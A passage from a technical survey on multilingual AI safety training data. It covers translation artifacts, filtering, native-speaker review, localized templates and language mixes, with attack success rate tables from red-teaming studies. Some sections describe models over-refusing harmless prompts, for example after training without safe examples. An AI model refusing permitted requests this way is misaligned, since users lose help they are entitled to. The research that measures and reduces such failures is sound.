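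For DPO, the better and worse answers should be produced in the same way. If a speaker of the language writes the better one and a machine translates the worse one, the model may learn to prefer natural wording and learn little about safety.

### What translation does to the data

| Artifact | Invented example | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent lost or softened | "Break into a car" becomes "get into a car". | The model sees a refusal of a harmless question and learns to over-refuse. |
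| Harmless text made to sound harmful | "Kill a background process" gets the verb for killing a person. | The model sees a helpful answer to a violent-sounding request and may refuse real ones less. |
| Stiff wording | "Provide a guide regarding the baking of bread" stands in for "How do I bake bread?" | The model learns to refuse harmful requests in stiff language and misses them in everyday speech. |
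| English names and laws left in place | A Hausa question about tax names the American tax office. | The model learns American harms and may not recognise local ones. |
| Stock refusals | Every refusal opens with "I must refuse this request". | The model links the phrase to a few topic words without weighing the request. |

The last column is conjecture. Researchers have measured some of these artifacts in translated text, but they haven't compared models trained with and without them.

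Softening has the best measurements, but they disagree. Al Sahili and colleagues had another model, Gemma-3-12B, label each prompt as harmful or benign without seeing its other versions. Of the prompts it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% benign after translation. When it saw the English and the translation side by side, it found softened intent in only 0.3% of items. The 6.7% figure includes the judge's mistakes, since its labels matched the original ones on only 88.7% of the English prompts. The 0.3% figure is probably too low, because model judges tend to be lenient. The researchers have designed a check by bilingual speakers but don't yet have results.

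Translation researchers call the opposite error "added toxicity". According to *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on Meta's translation system for 200 languages, it happens when the system picks the wrong word or adds one with no basis in the original. Lists of toxic words can catch some cases, but *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) warns that most of these lists are translated from an English list, so they can contain errors too.

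Indirect evidence suggests that foreign references matter. Akinode and colleagues made one version of their prompts that kept the Western names and settings, and another that used African ones. The models they tested refused the African version least often, but that version also contained more detail, so the names and settings may not be the only reason.

Stock refusals are also a problem for classifiers. Azime and colleagues trained one to recognise refusals in African languages, and it scored above 90 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But in their data every unsafe prompt is paired with a refusal and every safe prompt with a helpful answer, and the classifier is given both prompt and answer. It could get a high score by using the prompt alone, or by detecting the usual opening phrase of a refusal. A fairer test would include unsafe prompts with harmful answers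 and safe prompts with needless refusals.

### Filtering automatically

**Language identification** takes very little compute and finds text that the translator left in English. Al Sahili and colleagues found 274 such items (1.2%) among translations that had passed every format check. Most were short questions from XSTest, an English test of over-refusal.

This filter can't catch a refusal in the target language. If the translator replies in Swahili that it can't help, the reply is still valid Swahili, so the pipeline may store it as a harmful prompt. The model would learn to treat refusals as dangerous requests. HaloGuard's developers therefore run a separate detector for non-English refusals, and *SynthDetoxM* (2025) describes a multilingual classifier built for the same purpose.

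**Back-translation** uses a second system to turn the translation back into English, for comparison with the original. Al Sahili and colleagues did this with Meta's system and found average similarity scores of 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. A low score may come from the second system's own mistakes. A high score can also be misleading, because a phrase like "kill a process", translated word for word, may come back as perfect English even though the translation sounds violent to a speaker of the language. Back-translation is therefore better at finding missing content than stiff or alarming wording.

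**Quality estimation** uses a model to score a translation against its source. Akinode and colleagues used it to sort their translations into low, medium and high quality, and showed the ratings to the human editors so they could concentrate on the worst. Al Sahili and colleagues caution that such scores aren't comparable between languages. The scores can still rank translations within one language for review.

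### Review by speakers, and what AfriGuard gained from it

Human review costs far more than translation. Translating 2,000 prompts with GPT-5-mini costs less than $10, but a speaker of the target language who spends one minute on each prompt and its answer needs 33 hours to review them.

Checking only a sample takes less work but, as with test prompts, can miss rare errors. If a speaker finds no errors in $n$ randomly chosen items, the true error rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, 20 error-free items rule out error rates above roughly 15%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 300.

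AfriGuard used full review. It covers ten African languages, with about 2,000 prompts in each, half safe and half unsafe. Three native speakers and a coordinator worked on each language. The speakers first judged whether the English scenarios were plausible and true to the culture. At least 98.8% of ratings were good in nine languages, but only about 85% were good for Wolof, so some of the Wolof material had problems before translation. Three speakers then labelled the prompts as safe or unsafe, and reviewers corrected the translated prompts and answers, looking for translation artifacts and changes of intent.

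All three speakers gave the same label to 98.8% of prompts on average. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers told teams with low agreement to recheck their labels. They don't report how many translations the reviewers changed, which would have directly measured how often Google Translate spoils safety data.

Azime and colleagues then fine-tuned small open models on the data in two ways. Plain training used only prompts and answers, while structured training had the model state a safety label and a category of harm before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the results from 0 to 100:

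| Model and training | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Cultural understanding, African languages | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, before | 50.5 | 70.5 | 58.2 | 39.4 |
| Plain | 73.9 | 83.0 | 47.8 | 55.0 |
| Structured | 38.5 | 65.0 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Tiny Aya Earth, before | 50.3 | 78.4 | 44.0 | 35.3 |
| Plain | 68.7 | 84.4 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
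| Structured | 66.4 | 84.5 | 42.6 | 46.0 |

Plain training raised safety in the African languages by 18 to 23 points and narrowed the gap with English in both models. Some of the improvement came from clear refusals replacing garbled replies. Cultural understanding didn't improve, despite the local scenarios, and fell by 10 points in AfriqueQwen.

We can't tell from the experiment how much the speakers' review contributed. Most of the 46,306 training examples were probably in English, because AfriGuard's training split has only about 9,600 prompts in African languages. The test scenarios were new to the models, but Grok 3 and Google Translate had produced them too, so a model that had merely become used to that style would also score better.

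### Checking each language separately

A dataset's overall description may not be true of every language in it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 datasets for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. They audited 25 "slices", each containing one language's data from one dataset. Despite the paper's title, many of the slices are test prompts or labelled social media posts, which a team couldn't use directly to train a chat model.

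The methods sections for TukaBench and UbuntuGuard state that the text in both datasets was written in English and then machine-translated. Descriptions elsewhere omitted this, and both datasets were wrongly thought to be natively written. The audit also found that the public release of TukaBench had 300 Hausa prompts, while the paper describes 986. Only 6 of the 25 slices included a figure for annotator agreement in that language.

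The audit's main example is UbuntuGuard, which pairs conversations with written policies that the assistant should follow. Abdullahi and colleagues translated both with Google Translate and had a GPT-based tool score the translations out of 100. The Swahili policies scored 93.30 and the Hausa policies 66.37, below the researchers' own threshold of 70. Onuoha and colleagues call this a controlled comparison because both languages went through the same process. They object that the weak Hausa text stayed in the dataset.

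The full results complicate that account:

| Language | Policy score | Conversation score | Test pairs scored | Test pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | 95.33 | 96.93 | 345 | 345 |
| Akan | 94.70 | 97.92 | 313 | 313 |
| Swahili | 93.30 | 96.99 | 435 | 435 |
| Zulu | 82.85 | 96.35 | 344 | 318 |
| Xhosa | 69.68 | 95.26 | 391 | 263 |
| Hausa | 66.37 | 93.31 | 468 | 278 |
| Luganda | 62.08 | 94.49 | 166 | 74 |
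| Yoruba | 54.32 | 92.37 | 317 | 144 |
| Nyanja | 48.61 | 93.02 | 144 | 39 |
| Igbo | 42.62 | 92.36 | 388 | 98 |
| Tumbuka | 0.00 | 0.38 | 261 | 0 |

Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the test pairs that scored below 70, including 190 in Hausa. The training split is a bigger concern because they left it unscored to save money. If the Igbo translations there are like those in the test split, about 1,400 of the 1,854 Igbo training pairs would also score below 70.

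The scores are also a weak basis for comparing languages. Ewe and Akan score higher than Swahili, which has far more text online. Google Translate may really be better at them, or the scoring tool may be too poor at Ewe and Akan to detect errors. Speakers checked 20 pairs in each of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo to set the threshold, but nobody checked Ewe or Akan. The difference within Hausa is more convincing. Conversations scored 93.31 and policies 66.37, which suggests that formal text with conditions and rules is harder to translate than dialogue.

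The audit acknowledges three limits: one person rated each slice, it covers only three languages, and the search for datasets wasn't exhaustive. But the practice it recommends is sound and takes little work. For each language, a team should record who wrote the original text and in what language, which system translated it, how many items the translator refused, how many the filters removed, and how many a speaker of the language read. The team should also open the files and count them. An average over ten languages would have hidden both the complete failure in Tumbuka and the loss of three-quarters of the Igbo pairs.

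### Does better translation make a safer model?

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains the same model on the same safety prompts, translated at different levels of quality, and compares attack success rates. The closest is the Hindi study by Paul and colleagues, but it measured general ability.

Researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 200,000 English training examples plus Hindi translations of English examples. With 60,000 Hindi examples, the model scored 42.2% on a mathematics test when Llama did the translation and 38.4% when Google did. With 200,000 unfiltered examples, however, the Google version did better on three of the four tests. The researchers also tried keeping only translations that a model judge gave full marks, which removed about half the data. After SFT and DPO, the filtered and unfiltered versions performed about equally well overall,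 either because the poor translations did little harm or because the extra examples made up for them.

These results may not carry over to safety. A model can still learn the right method from a clumsy translation of a mathematics problem, but if a translation softens a harmful prompt and keeps the refusal, the model learns the wrong behaviour. Both versions also used Google's translations of the unsafe examples, so even a safety test of these models would not have compared two translations of the same harmful prompts.

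AfriGuard's reviewers have already corrected Google's translations, which is half of the work for the missing experiment. Someone could now train one copy of a model on the raw translations and another on the corrected ones, then compare their ASR and over-refusal in each language on prompts that native speakers wrote.

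## Writing safety data in the target language and adapting it to local harms

Translated data covers only harms that somebody first wrote about in English. It can teach a model to refuse bomb-making instructions in Filipino, but it is unlikely to include a question about why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't go to school. A team can pay speakers of the target language to write prompts like this, or adapt translated prompts by replacing the foreign people, places and events with local ones.

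### Collecting prompts from native speakers

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built the Aya red-teaming set, which they describe as the first multilingual set of human-written attack prompts that separates global from local harms. It has 7,419 prompts, roughly 800 to 1,000 in each of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino.

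The researchers paid native speakers to write prompts about a list of harm categories. For each prompt, the writer recorded the dialect, translated the prompt into English twice (once for the overall message and once more literally), chose the categories that applied, and marked the harm as global or local. The researchers set no length or tone, and they told writers not to use Google Translate for the English versions.

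The Hindi prompts still lost some of their native character. The writers used Latin letters, as many people do online, but the researchers converted the prompts with Google Translate before running any experiments. A team that expects users to type Hindi in Latin letters should keep both the original and converted prompts.

Recruiting people for this work is hard, especially specialists. *How I Aligned Your Model* sought unpaid raters for a sample of MSafeTemp, its large set of machine-generated prompts from October 2026. It looked for native or fluent speakers with professional experience in AI safety, content moderation or similar work. The team prepared forms in 60 languages and received 15 submissions in 11 languages, none of them African or South Asian.

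### Deciding what counts as a local harm

Writers labeled 34% of the Aya prompts "local", with shares ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Some of that spread may come from how writers applied the label rather than from the languages, since the guidelines mention that many submissions were labeled incorrectly.

The examples in the guidelines show why people found it difficult to tell global harms from local ones. A request for bomb-making instructions is labeled global. A question about the best way to consume marijuana is labeled local, because many countries allow it. A Persian sentence that calls a baby a "little monkey" is also labeled local, because the phrase is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian.

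A model should handle these two local cases differently. The right answer about marijuana depends on where the user lives, whereas an insult is offensive everywhere and the model needs local knowledge only to recognise it. A single "local" label mixes the two, so a team would do better to ask its writers whether it takes local knowledge to see the harm, and whether people elsewhere would object once somebody explained it.

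### Protecting annotators and measuring agreement

People who write or rate these prompts have to read about violence, sexual crime and self-harm. The MSafeTemp raters first saw a warning listing the categories of harm. Each session had at most 40 prompts and lasted about 30 minutes, and raters could skip any item or stop without giving a reason. The researchers stored ratings under random identifiers, kept contact details separately, and pointed participants to counselling services. An ethics board approved the study.

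Teams that let raters skip questions should plan for missing judgements. The only French rater skipped the safety question on the last 17 of 40 prompts, which left 23 safety judgements for French.

To find out whether a label depends on who gave it, at least two speakers need to label the same prompts separately. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label.

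Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. One German rater accepted all 40 of MSafeTemp's safety labels and the other accepted 39, so they agreed on 97.5% of prompts. Chance agreement was also 97.5% because the first rater never varied, so kappa was zero. Kappa was also zero in Ukrainian, where the raters agreed on only 27 of 40 prompts. Teams should therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa.

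Some projects settle disagreements by discussion. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) used this approach for harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers among the researchers corrected machine translations, adapted them to local life, and checked one another's work against a shared guideline until they reached consensus. This probably improves the data, but a team should save everyone's answers before the discussion because it needs them to calculate agreement.

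### Training on global and local harms

Aakanksha and colleagues used their prompts to test whether local harms need separate training. They had too few native prompts to train on, so they took 50 global and 50 local ones per language and had Command R+, a multilingual model, write variations. Command R+ and a second model answered each prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. This gave 5,457 safety examples, which the researchers mixed with 30,000 general ones.

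They trained Aya 23 8B, an open multilingual model, in six of the eight languages. They trained one version only on global harms, another only on local harms, and a third on both. The table shows the share of harmful answers to the human-written prompts.

| Safety prompts in training | Method | Harmful answers, local prompts | Harmful answers, global prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | about 26% | about 36% |
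| Global only | SFT | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| Local only | SFT | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Both | SFT | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Global only | SFT, then DPO | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | SFT, then DPO | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | SFT, then DPO | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on either global or local harms reduced harmful answers to both kinds of prompt. Training on global prompts alone cut harmful answers to local prompts by more than half.

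Training only on local harms also worked best against global harms, but the difference was clear only with DPO. With SFT, the three versions performed similarly. The researchers call the DPO result surprising and do not explain it. It should be replicated before anyone bases a data plan on it, particularly because many writers had trouble with the global and local labels. Still, it is evidence against the worry that time spent on local harms weakens protection against common ones.

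Training on both kinds of harm with SFT and DPO reduced harmful answers by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French, where harmful answers to local prompts increased.

GPT-4 graded the answers more leniently than native speakers did. When native speakers graded a sample, they found 30.5% of that version's answers harmful, while GPT-4 found 14.4%. For the original model, the figures were 56.7% and 30.8%. Training clearly helped by either measure, but the rates in the table are probably about half of what native speakers would report.

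### Localizing with templates

MSafeTemp falls between translation and native writing. Its training part expands 2,500 harmful English prompts into 1.84 million prompts in 44 languages. A separate test part expands 200 English prompts into 60 languages. A harmless request, adapted for Indonesian, illustrates the steps.

1. Google's open model Gemma 4 finds the shortest phrases that carry the harm and replaces each with a slot named after its type. "How do I make a chocolate cake for a birthday party?" becomes "How do I make FOOD for OCCASION?"
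2. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template makes sense on its own and keeps the original intent. If it fails, Gemma gets up to two more tries.
3. Gemma translates the text around the slots: "Bagaimana cara membuat FOOD untuk OCCASION?" The judge checks the result, and Gemma repairs only the parts that the judge flagged. It also writes two paraphrases, which gives three templates per prompt and language.
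4. Gemma fills the slots in the target language. Generic terms would be "kue cokelat" (chocolate cake) and "pesta ulang tahun" (birthday party). Local terms would be "ketupat" (rice cakes in woven palm leaves) and "Lebaran" (the Indonesian name for Eid al-Fitr).
5. The judge checks the finished prompts for language quality, coherence, and whether they are still harmful.

Real templates also get a harmless version. If the slot held a drug name, for example, the harmless version might name a spice. The two prompts then share almost all their wording, so a model can't learn to tell them apart by style.

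The template also reduces refusals by the translating model, because Gemma translates a sentence with gaps instead of a complete harmful request.

The local terms come from a "cultural card" for each language, which lists groups, organisations, events, public figures and institutions, with notes on how each may appear in a sentence. A judge rejects a term that doesn't fit its slot in the sentence, makes no historical sense, or swaps victim and perpetrator. Gemma wrote the cards and a Gemini model checked them. People reviewed only the cards for the few languages that the researchers knew, so for most languages the local details come from a model and no person has checked them.

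| Stage (training part) | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Translated templates | 99.5% |
| Generic harmful prompts, final check | about 99% |
| Harmless prompts | 52% |
| Templates that could take a local term | 28% |
| Localized prompts, final check | 91% to 95% |

Most requests had no natural place for a local term, and localized prompts make up only about 5% of the training split. The local terms are also repetitive, with only 2,317 different terms across about 122,000 slots, or about 54 per language. Because every prompt is derived from an English one, the method can't produce prompts about a harm whose basic form is missing from the English set.

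The human raters scored the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful. This disagreement matters for training because each harmless prompt is paired with a helpful answer.

### Are localized prompts harder?

The researchers compared generic and local terms on the test part in 58 languages. The table shows average attack success rates.

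| Model | Translated, generic terms | Localized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 13.1% | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.1% | 12.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.9% | 27.3% |

Localized prompts succeeded less often than translated ones against most of the leading models, but more often against Apertus 8B and Olmo 3 7B. Naming a real extremist group may make a request easier to recognise as harmful. The choice of prompts may also explain some of the difference, since only about a quarter of the test templates could take a local term, while the translated averages seem to cover all of them.

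A smaller comparison avoids that problem by using the same requests in the same 12 languages. Because Gemma normally rephrases the sentence around local terms, the comparison also includes a version that changes only the terms. Apertus 8B answered 11.2% of the generic prompts harmfully, 13.1% of those with only the terms changed, and 13.9% of the fully localized ones. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 14.0%, 13.3% and 14.4%. The local terms therefore made little difference to how often these models answered harmfully.

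Using local terms made more difference to which requests the models failed on. Of the requests that succeeded with either generic or local terms, only 40% to 45% succeeded with both. About 45% of the rest succeeded only with local terms, so a test with generic terms alone would have missed roughly a quarter of the failures.

This is a good reason to add localized prompts to a test or training set, but not to replace translated prompts with them. A team that swapped its translated test for a localized one would see a lower attack success rate for most models and might mistake the drop for progress.

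Even a quarter probably overstates the effect of culture. Elsewhere in the same study, testing only one filling per template missed about half of the templates that could be broken, so a second set of generic terms would also have exposed new failures. Comparing two generic sets would show how much of the effect is local.

### Native and localized training data in Indonesian and Singlish

In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) localized English prompts and also wrote data directly in Indonesian. They translated two English prompt sets with Google Translate and rated a sample of 100. One set read badly, and the other was full of foreign references. A native speaker then edited the translations, changing "social security number" to NIK (the Indonesian identity number), "DeShawn" to "Slamet" and pounds to kilograms.

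The researchers wrote 321 prompts by hand about harms specific to Indonesia, then expanded the set to 1,042 with the open model QwQ-32B and checked every result. They also considered GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but those models' safety filters blocked the sensitive topics. The categories include ethnic stereotypes, religious insults, supernatural claims, and misuse of Pancasila, the state ideology, to justify abuses.

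Including some of these categories is a political choice. For example, under the guidelines a model should refuse to advocate regional separatism, a rule that many people in Indonesia would support and some would not. Native speakers can identify a local norm, but a developer still has to decide whether to enforce it.

Azmi and colleagues used 500 of the resulting 2,514 prompts for a test in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. GPT-4o wrote safe answers to the other 2,014, and they used these to fine-tune Sailor2, an open model for Southeast Asian languages. They report that this significantly improved safety while preserving performance on other tasks. They compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the edited translations and how much from the native prompts.

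Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, built prompts from existing posts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. Singlish mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and its online slang changes quickly. The researchers took posts from a local forum and Singaporean Reddit groups and put them into 21 templates designed to cover different user intents. They trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asia, on 25,000 examples, half of them safe. GPT-4o wrote the refusals using a list of harmful Singlish terms.

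One of their methods, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. The safe prompts had only one answer each, so they were usable with KTO but not with DPO.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
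| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |

Without safe prompts in the second stage, the model refused about a quarter to a third of harmless Singlish prompts, so it is worth collecting ordinary posts as well as toxic ones.

The paper's abstract gives a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The real improvement may still be larger. After SFT and KTO, the toxic answers and the refusals add up to 108.3%, so nearly all of the "toxic" answers must also have counted as refusals. They may have repeated a slur while declining, or the toxicity classifier may have made mistakes. The test prompts came from the same forums as the training data, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of Singlish conversation.

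### Which kind of data trains a safer model?

Supporters of native data argue that translating a dataset can't add content the original lacks. Lim and colleagues say machine translation may not capture mixed languages and local expressions. Aakanksha and colleagues add that English datasets tend to focus on Western harms, which better translation wouldn't change.

The arguments for translation are that it can cover more languages and keep prompts comparable across them. Even Aakanksha and colleagues translated their English prompts for one test, because native writers in different languages might have chosen harms of different severity. The MSafeTemp researchers accept that human-written attack prompts have the highest quality, but say they are slow and costly to collect and rarely available at scale in low-resource languages. They present templates as a way to get local content without that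 expense.

These points are compatible, but no published experiment seems to show which kind of data gives the most safety for the money. Aakanksha and colleagues compared local with global harms, but used native prompts for both. The Indonesian and Singlish studies include no model trained on plain translations. MSafeTemp's training runs sharply reduced attack success, but they used the whole mixture, so they can't show what the localized 5% contributed.

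The "native" training sets are not purely native either. In all three studies, a model wrote the preferred answers to harmful prompts, and in the Aya and Indonesian work it also wrote many of the prompts. Onuoha and colleagues found that people had mistaken two translated African datasets for native ones, and calling a dataset "native" can also hide the fact that a model wrote part of it.

Oppong and colleagues measured how strongly harmful prompts activated the pattern linked to refusal in English. In most combinations of model and language, both literal and localized prompts produced less than 10% of the English signal. Localization weakened the signal in Hausa in all three models they report, but had mixed effects in Amharic and Swahili. Changing the language affected the signal far more than changing the local details, which suggests that a team should get enough data in the language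 before localizing it. But this evidence comes from internal measurements, and the study didn't train any models.

Researchers could use its paired prompts for part of the missing experiment. They could train one copy of a model on the literal versions, another on the localized versions, and a third on the same number of native prompts. All three would need to be trained with the same harmless examples and evaluated on a test written by native writers who did not work on the training data.

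### Spending a fixed budget

Until somebody runs that experiment, any rule for dividing a budget is a judgement. A reasonable one is to use translation for harms known everywhere and save speakers' time for what only they can do. Suppose a team can afford 100 hours of speakers' time in one language, and that writing and labelling a prompt takes five minutes:

- 40 hours for about 480 native test prompts, half of them harmless, which never enter the training data.
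- 30 hours for about 360 training prompts on local harms, with harmless counterparts.
- 20 hours for reviewing about 1,200 translated training prompts, at one minute each.
- 10 hours for correcting a list of local people, groups and events for use in templates.

The baseline test comes first because without it the team can't tell whether the rest of the spending helped. The list of terms costs little relative to its effect, since a few dozen terms may appear in thousands of prompts. If the test shows the model still fails on common harms such as weapons or fraud, the team should move hours from writing local prompts to reviewing translations. If the model already refuses those requests reliably, the team can move most of the review time to local harms.

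## How much non-English data is needed, and in which languages

A team that serves twenty languages has to decide how to divide its examples among them, but the published results conflict. In some studies, English data alone removed most of the unsafe behaviour in other languages, while in others even data in the target language barely helped. The results differ partly because researchers count their data differently.

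### Four quantities that studies confuse

"More multilingual data" can mean more examples in total, more examples per language, more languages, or a larger share of safety data in the whole training mix. If a team makes $n$ safety examples in each of $k$ languages and adds $G$ general examples, then:

$$N = k \times n \qquad\qquad s = \frac{N}{N + G}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of safety examples and $s$ is their share of the mix. With a fixed $N$, every added language leaves fewer examples for the others. If a study instead fixes $n$, the number of examples per language, adding languages increases the total, and any improvement may come from the extra training.

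| Training data | Languages | Safety examples | Per language | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefusEU, all languages | 12 | 34,668 | 2,889 | 100% |
| RefusEU, English only | 1 | 2,889 | 2,889 | 100% |
| MSafeTemp, SFT stage | 44 | 408,816 | about 9,300 on average | 18% |

The share of safety data depends on how one counts it. MSafeTemp's safety data is 18% of the examples but 26.5% of what the model trained on, because the researchers sampled it more often than the general data.

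The number of distinct requests matters too. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes its training prompts from XSafety, which has 28,000 prompts but only 2,800 distinct requests, each in ten languages.

### RefusEU: the same data in 12 European languages

The most detailed experiment on language mixes is in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, which introduced the RefusEU dataset. Each example has a harmful question, a refusal for the model to prefer, and a harmful answer for it to reject. The study treats English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

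The researchers used DPO on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals other developers had removed. They compared four mixes and tested each model on 1,400 harmful prompts per language. The table shows average attack success rates (ASR).

| Training data | Examples | 8B, all 12 | 8B, low-resource | 70B, all 12 | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.38% | 58.99% | 67.93% | 68.69% |
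| Balanced (all 12 languages) | 34,668 | 3.52% | 5.98% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| High-resource only | 17,334 | 3.20% | 3.85% | 2.89% | 5.18% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 3.29% | 5.12% | 9.06% |
| No English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.89% | 2.01% | 2.86% |

Balanced data gave the lowest ASR for the 70B model but the highest of the four mixes for the 8B model, although the paper's text says it gave the lowest for both. The 70B results are good evidence for covering more languages. In Slovenian, for example, the ASR was 19.80% after English-only training and 1.47% after balanced training.

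However, the amount of data changed along with the languages. Every run went through its data three times, so the balanced models trained on twelve times as many examples as the English-only ones. The 70B model may have needed Slovenian data or just more training. A fairer test would compare 2,889 English examples with 2,889 spread over all 12 languages, about 240 in each.

Chance probably played a part as well. Leaving English out of the balanced mix removes only a twelfth of the data, yet the 8B model's ASR fell from 3.52% to 2.13% while the 70B model's rose from 0.47% to 2.01%. The study reports only one run of each mix, so we can't tell how much the figures would vary between runs.

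### Refusing in the wrong language

The 8B model did well with English-only data, but it often answered in the wrong language. It matched the language of the prompt only 45% of the time in German, 41% in Czech and 23% in Slovak. With balanced training, it still answered French prompts in French only 22% of the time. The 70B model almost always used the right language, whatever the training mix.

The small model may have refused so reliably after English-only training partly because it switched languages. The original 8B model, with its refusals intact, nearly always answered in the prompt's language and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 18.49% in the low-resource languages, compared with 3.29% for the retrained model.

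The researchers also trained 8B models on one language at a time, and most of the results for Slovak prompts fit this explanation. The French-trained model had an ASR of 1.87% but answered in Slovak only 7.6% of the time. The Italian-trained model answered in Slovak 78.6% of the time and had an ASR of 25.32%. The Lithuanian-trained model is an exception, since it answered in Slovak only 5.1% of the time but had an ASR of 12.32%. So a low ASR here doesn't prove that the model has learned to refuse in Slovak, and answering in the wrong language is also a problem for users.

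RefusEU has no harmless prompts, and the study doesn't report over-refusal. When the MSafeTemp researchers tested a public RefusEU model on MultiJail, its ASR averaged 0.0% across nine languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which RefusEU doesn't cover. The safety training may have transferred unusually well to those languages, or the model may be refusing almost everything.

### Which language teaches the most

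The single-language runs give the cleanest evidence on which language to choose, because every run used the same number of examples (2,889). The last column below is the average over the 11 languages that were not in the training data.

| Training language | ASR in that language | Average ASR in the other 11 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94% | 2.7% |
| French | 1.14% | 3.7% |
| German | 1.21% | 6.2% |
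| Polish | 3.43% | 8.6% |
| Czech | 1.24% | 8.9% |
| Spanish | 0.79% | 8.9% |
| Italian | 4.71% | 11.4% |
| Slovenian | 1.57% | 11.6% |
| Slovak | 5.00% | 11.7% |
| Portuguese | 4.86% | 12.1% |
| Lithuanian | 4.96% | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 8.07% | 22.0% |

English training transferred best and Latvian training worst, although even Latvian data lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from about 59%. In 7 of the 11 other languages, English data gave a lower ASR than the same number of examples in the language itself. In Portuguese, for instance, the ASR was 0.36% after English training and 4.86% after Portuguese training.

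Poor training pairs probably don't explain the Latvian result. A researcher reviewed 100 pairs per language and found that 63 of the Latvian answers marked as harmful were actually dangerous. The figures for French (63) and German (57) were no higher, yet both languages transferred much better.

Training often transferred better between related languages. After training on Spanish, the ASR in Portuguese was 1.93%, and after training on Portuguese, the ASR in Spanish was 2.07%, both far below those models' averages. Training on Czech also worked fairly well in Polish (3.88%). But training on Lithuanian left an ASR of 13.79% in Latvian, a related language, compared with only 6.16% after training on English. A related language seems to be a useful source of training data only if the model already knows it well.

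### When translated data barely helps

Two years earlier, Shen and colleagues found much less benefit from training. They machine-translated an English dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers into nine other languages. They then trained the base version of LLaMA-2 7B, which had no safety training, on all ten languages together. The low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian.

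| Training | Harmful answers, high-resource | Harmful answers, low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| SFT, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |

SFT reduced harmful answers by 20 points in high-resource languages and by about 10 in low-resource ones. The paper's text puts the low-resource reduction at under 7 points, which doesn't match its averages. Adding RLHF undid much of the gain, probably because the reward model was no better than chance in low-resource languages. SFT on one low-resource language at a time didn't help at all, even in low-resource languages.

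Shen and colleagues blame pretraining because the base model was about equally unsafe in every language, and the gap opened only during alignment training, even though that training used the same amount of data for each language. If they are right, pretraining is a bottleneck that more safety data can't remove.

Their direct test of this idea is weak. They repeated the SFT on ALMA, a version of LLaMA-2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. Harmful answers fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. The training data could also have caused the gap. Each language had the same amount of data, but the quality may have differed, and a small translation model may have produced poor Kamba and Igbo text.

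### Toxicity falls in many languages after English training

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, got a far more encouraging result from English data alone. They used DPO with 24,576 English prompts, each followed by a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then had the models continue toxic openings in 17 languages, 25 times each, and counted how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

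| Model | Before | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
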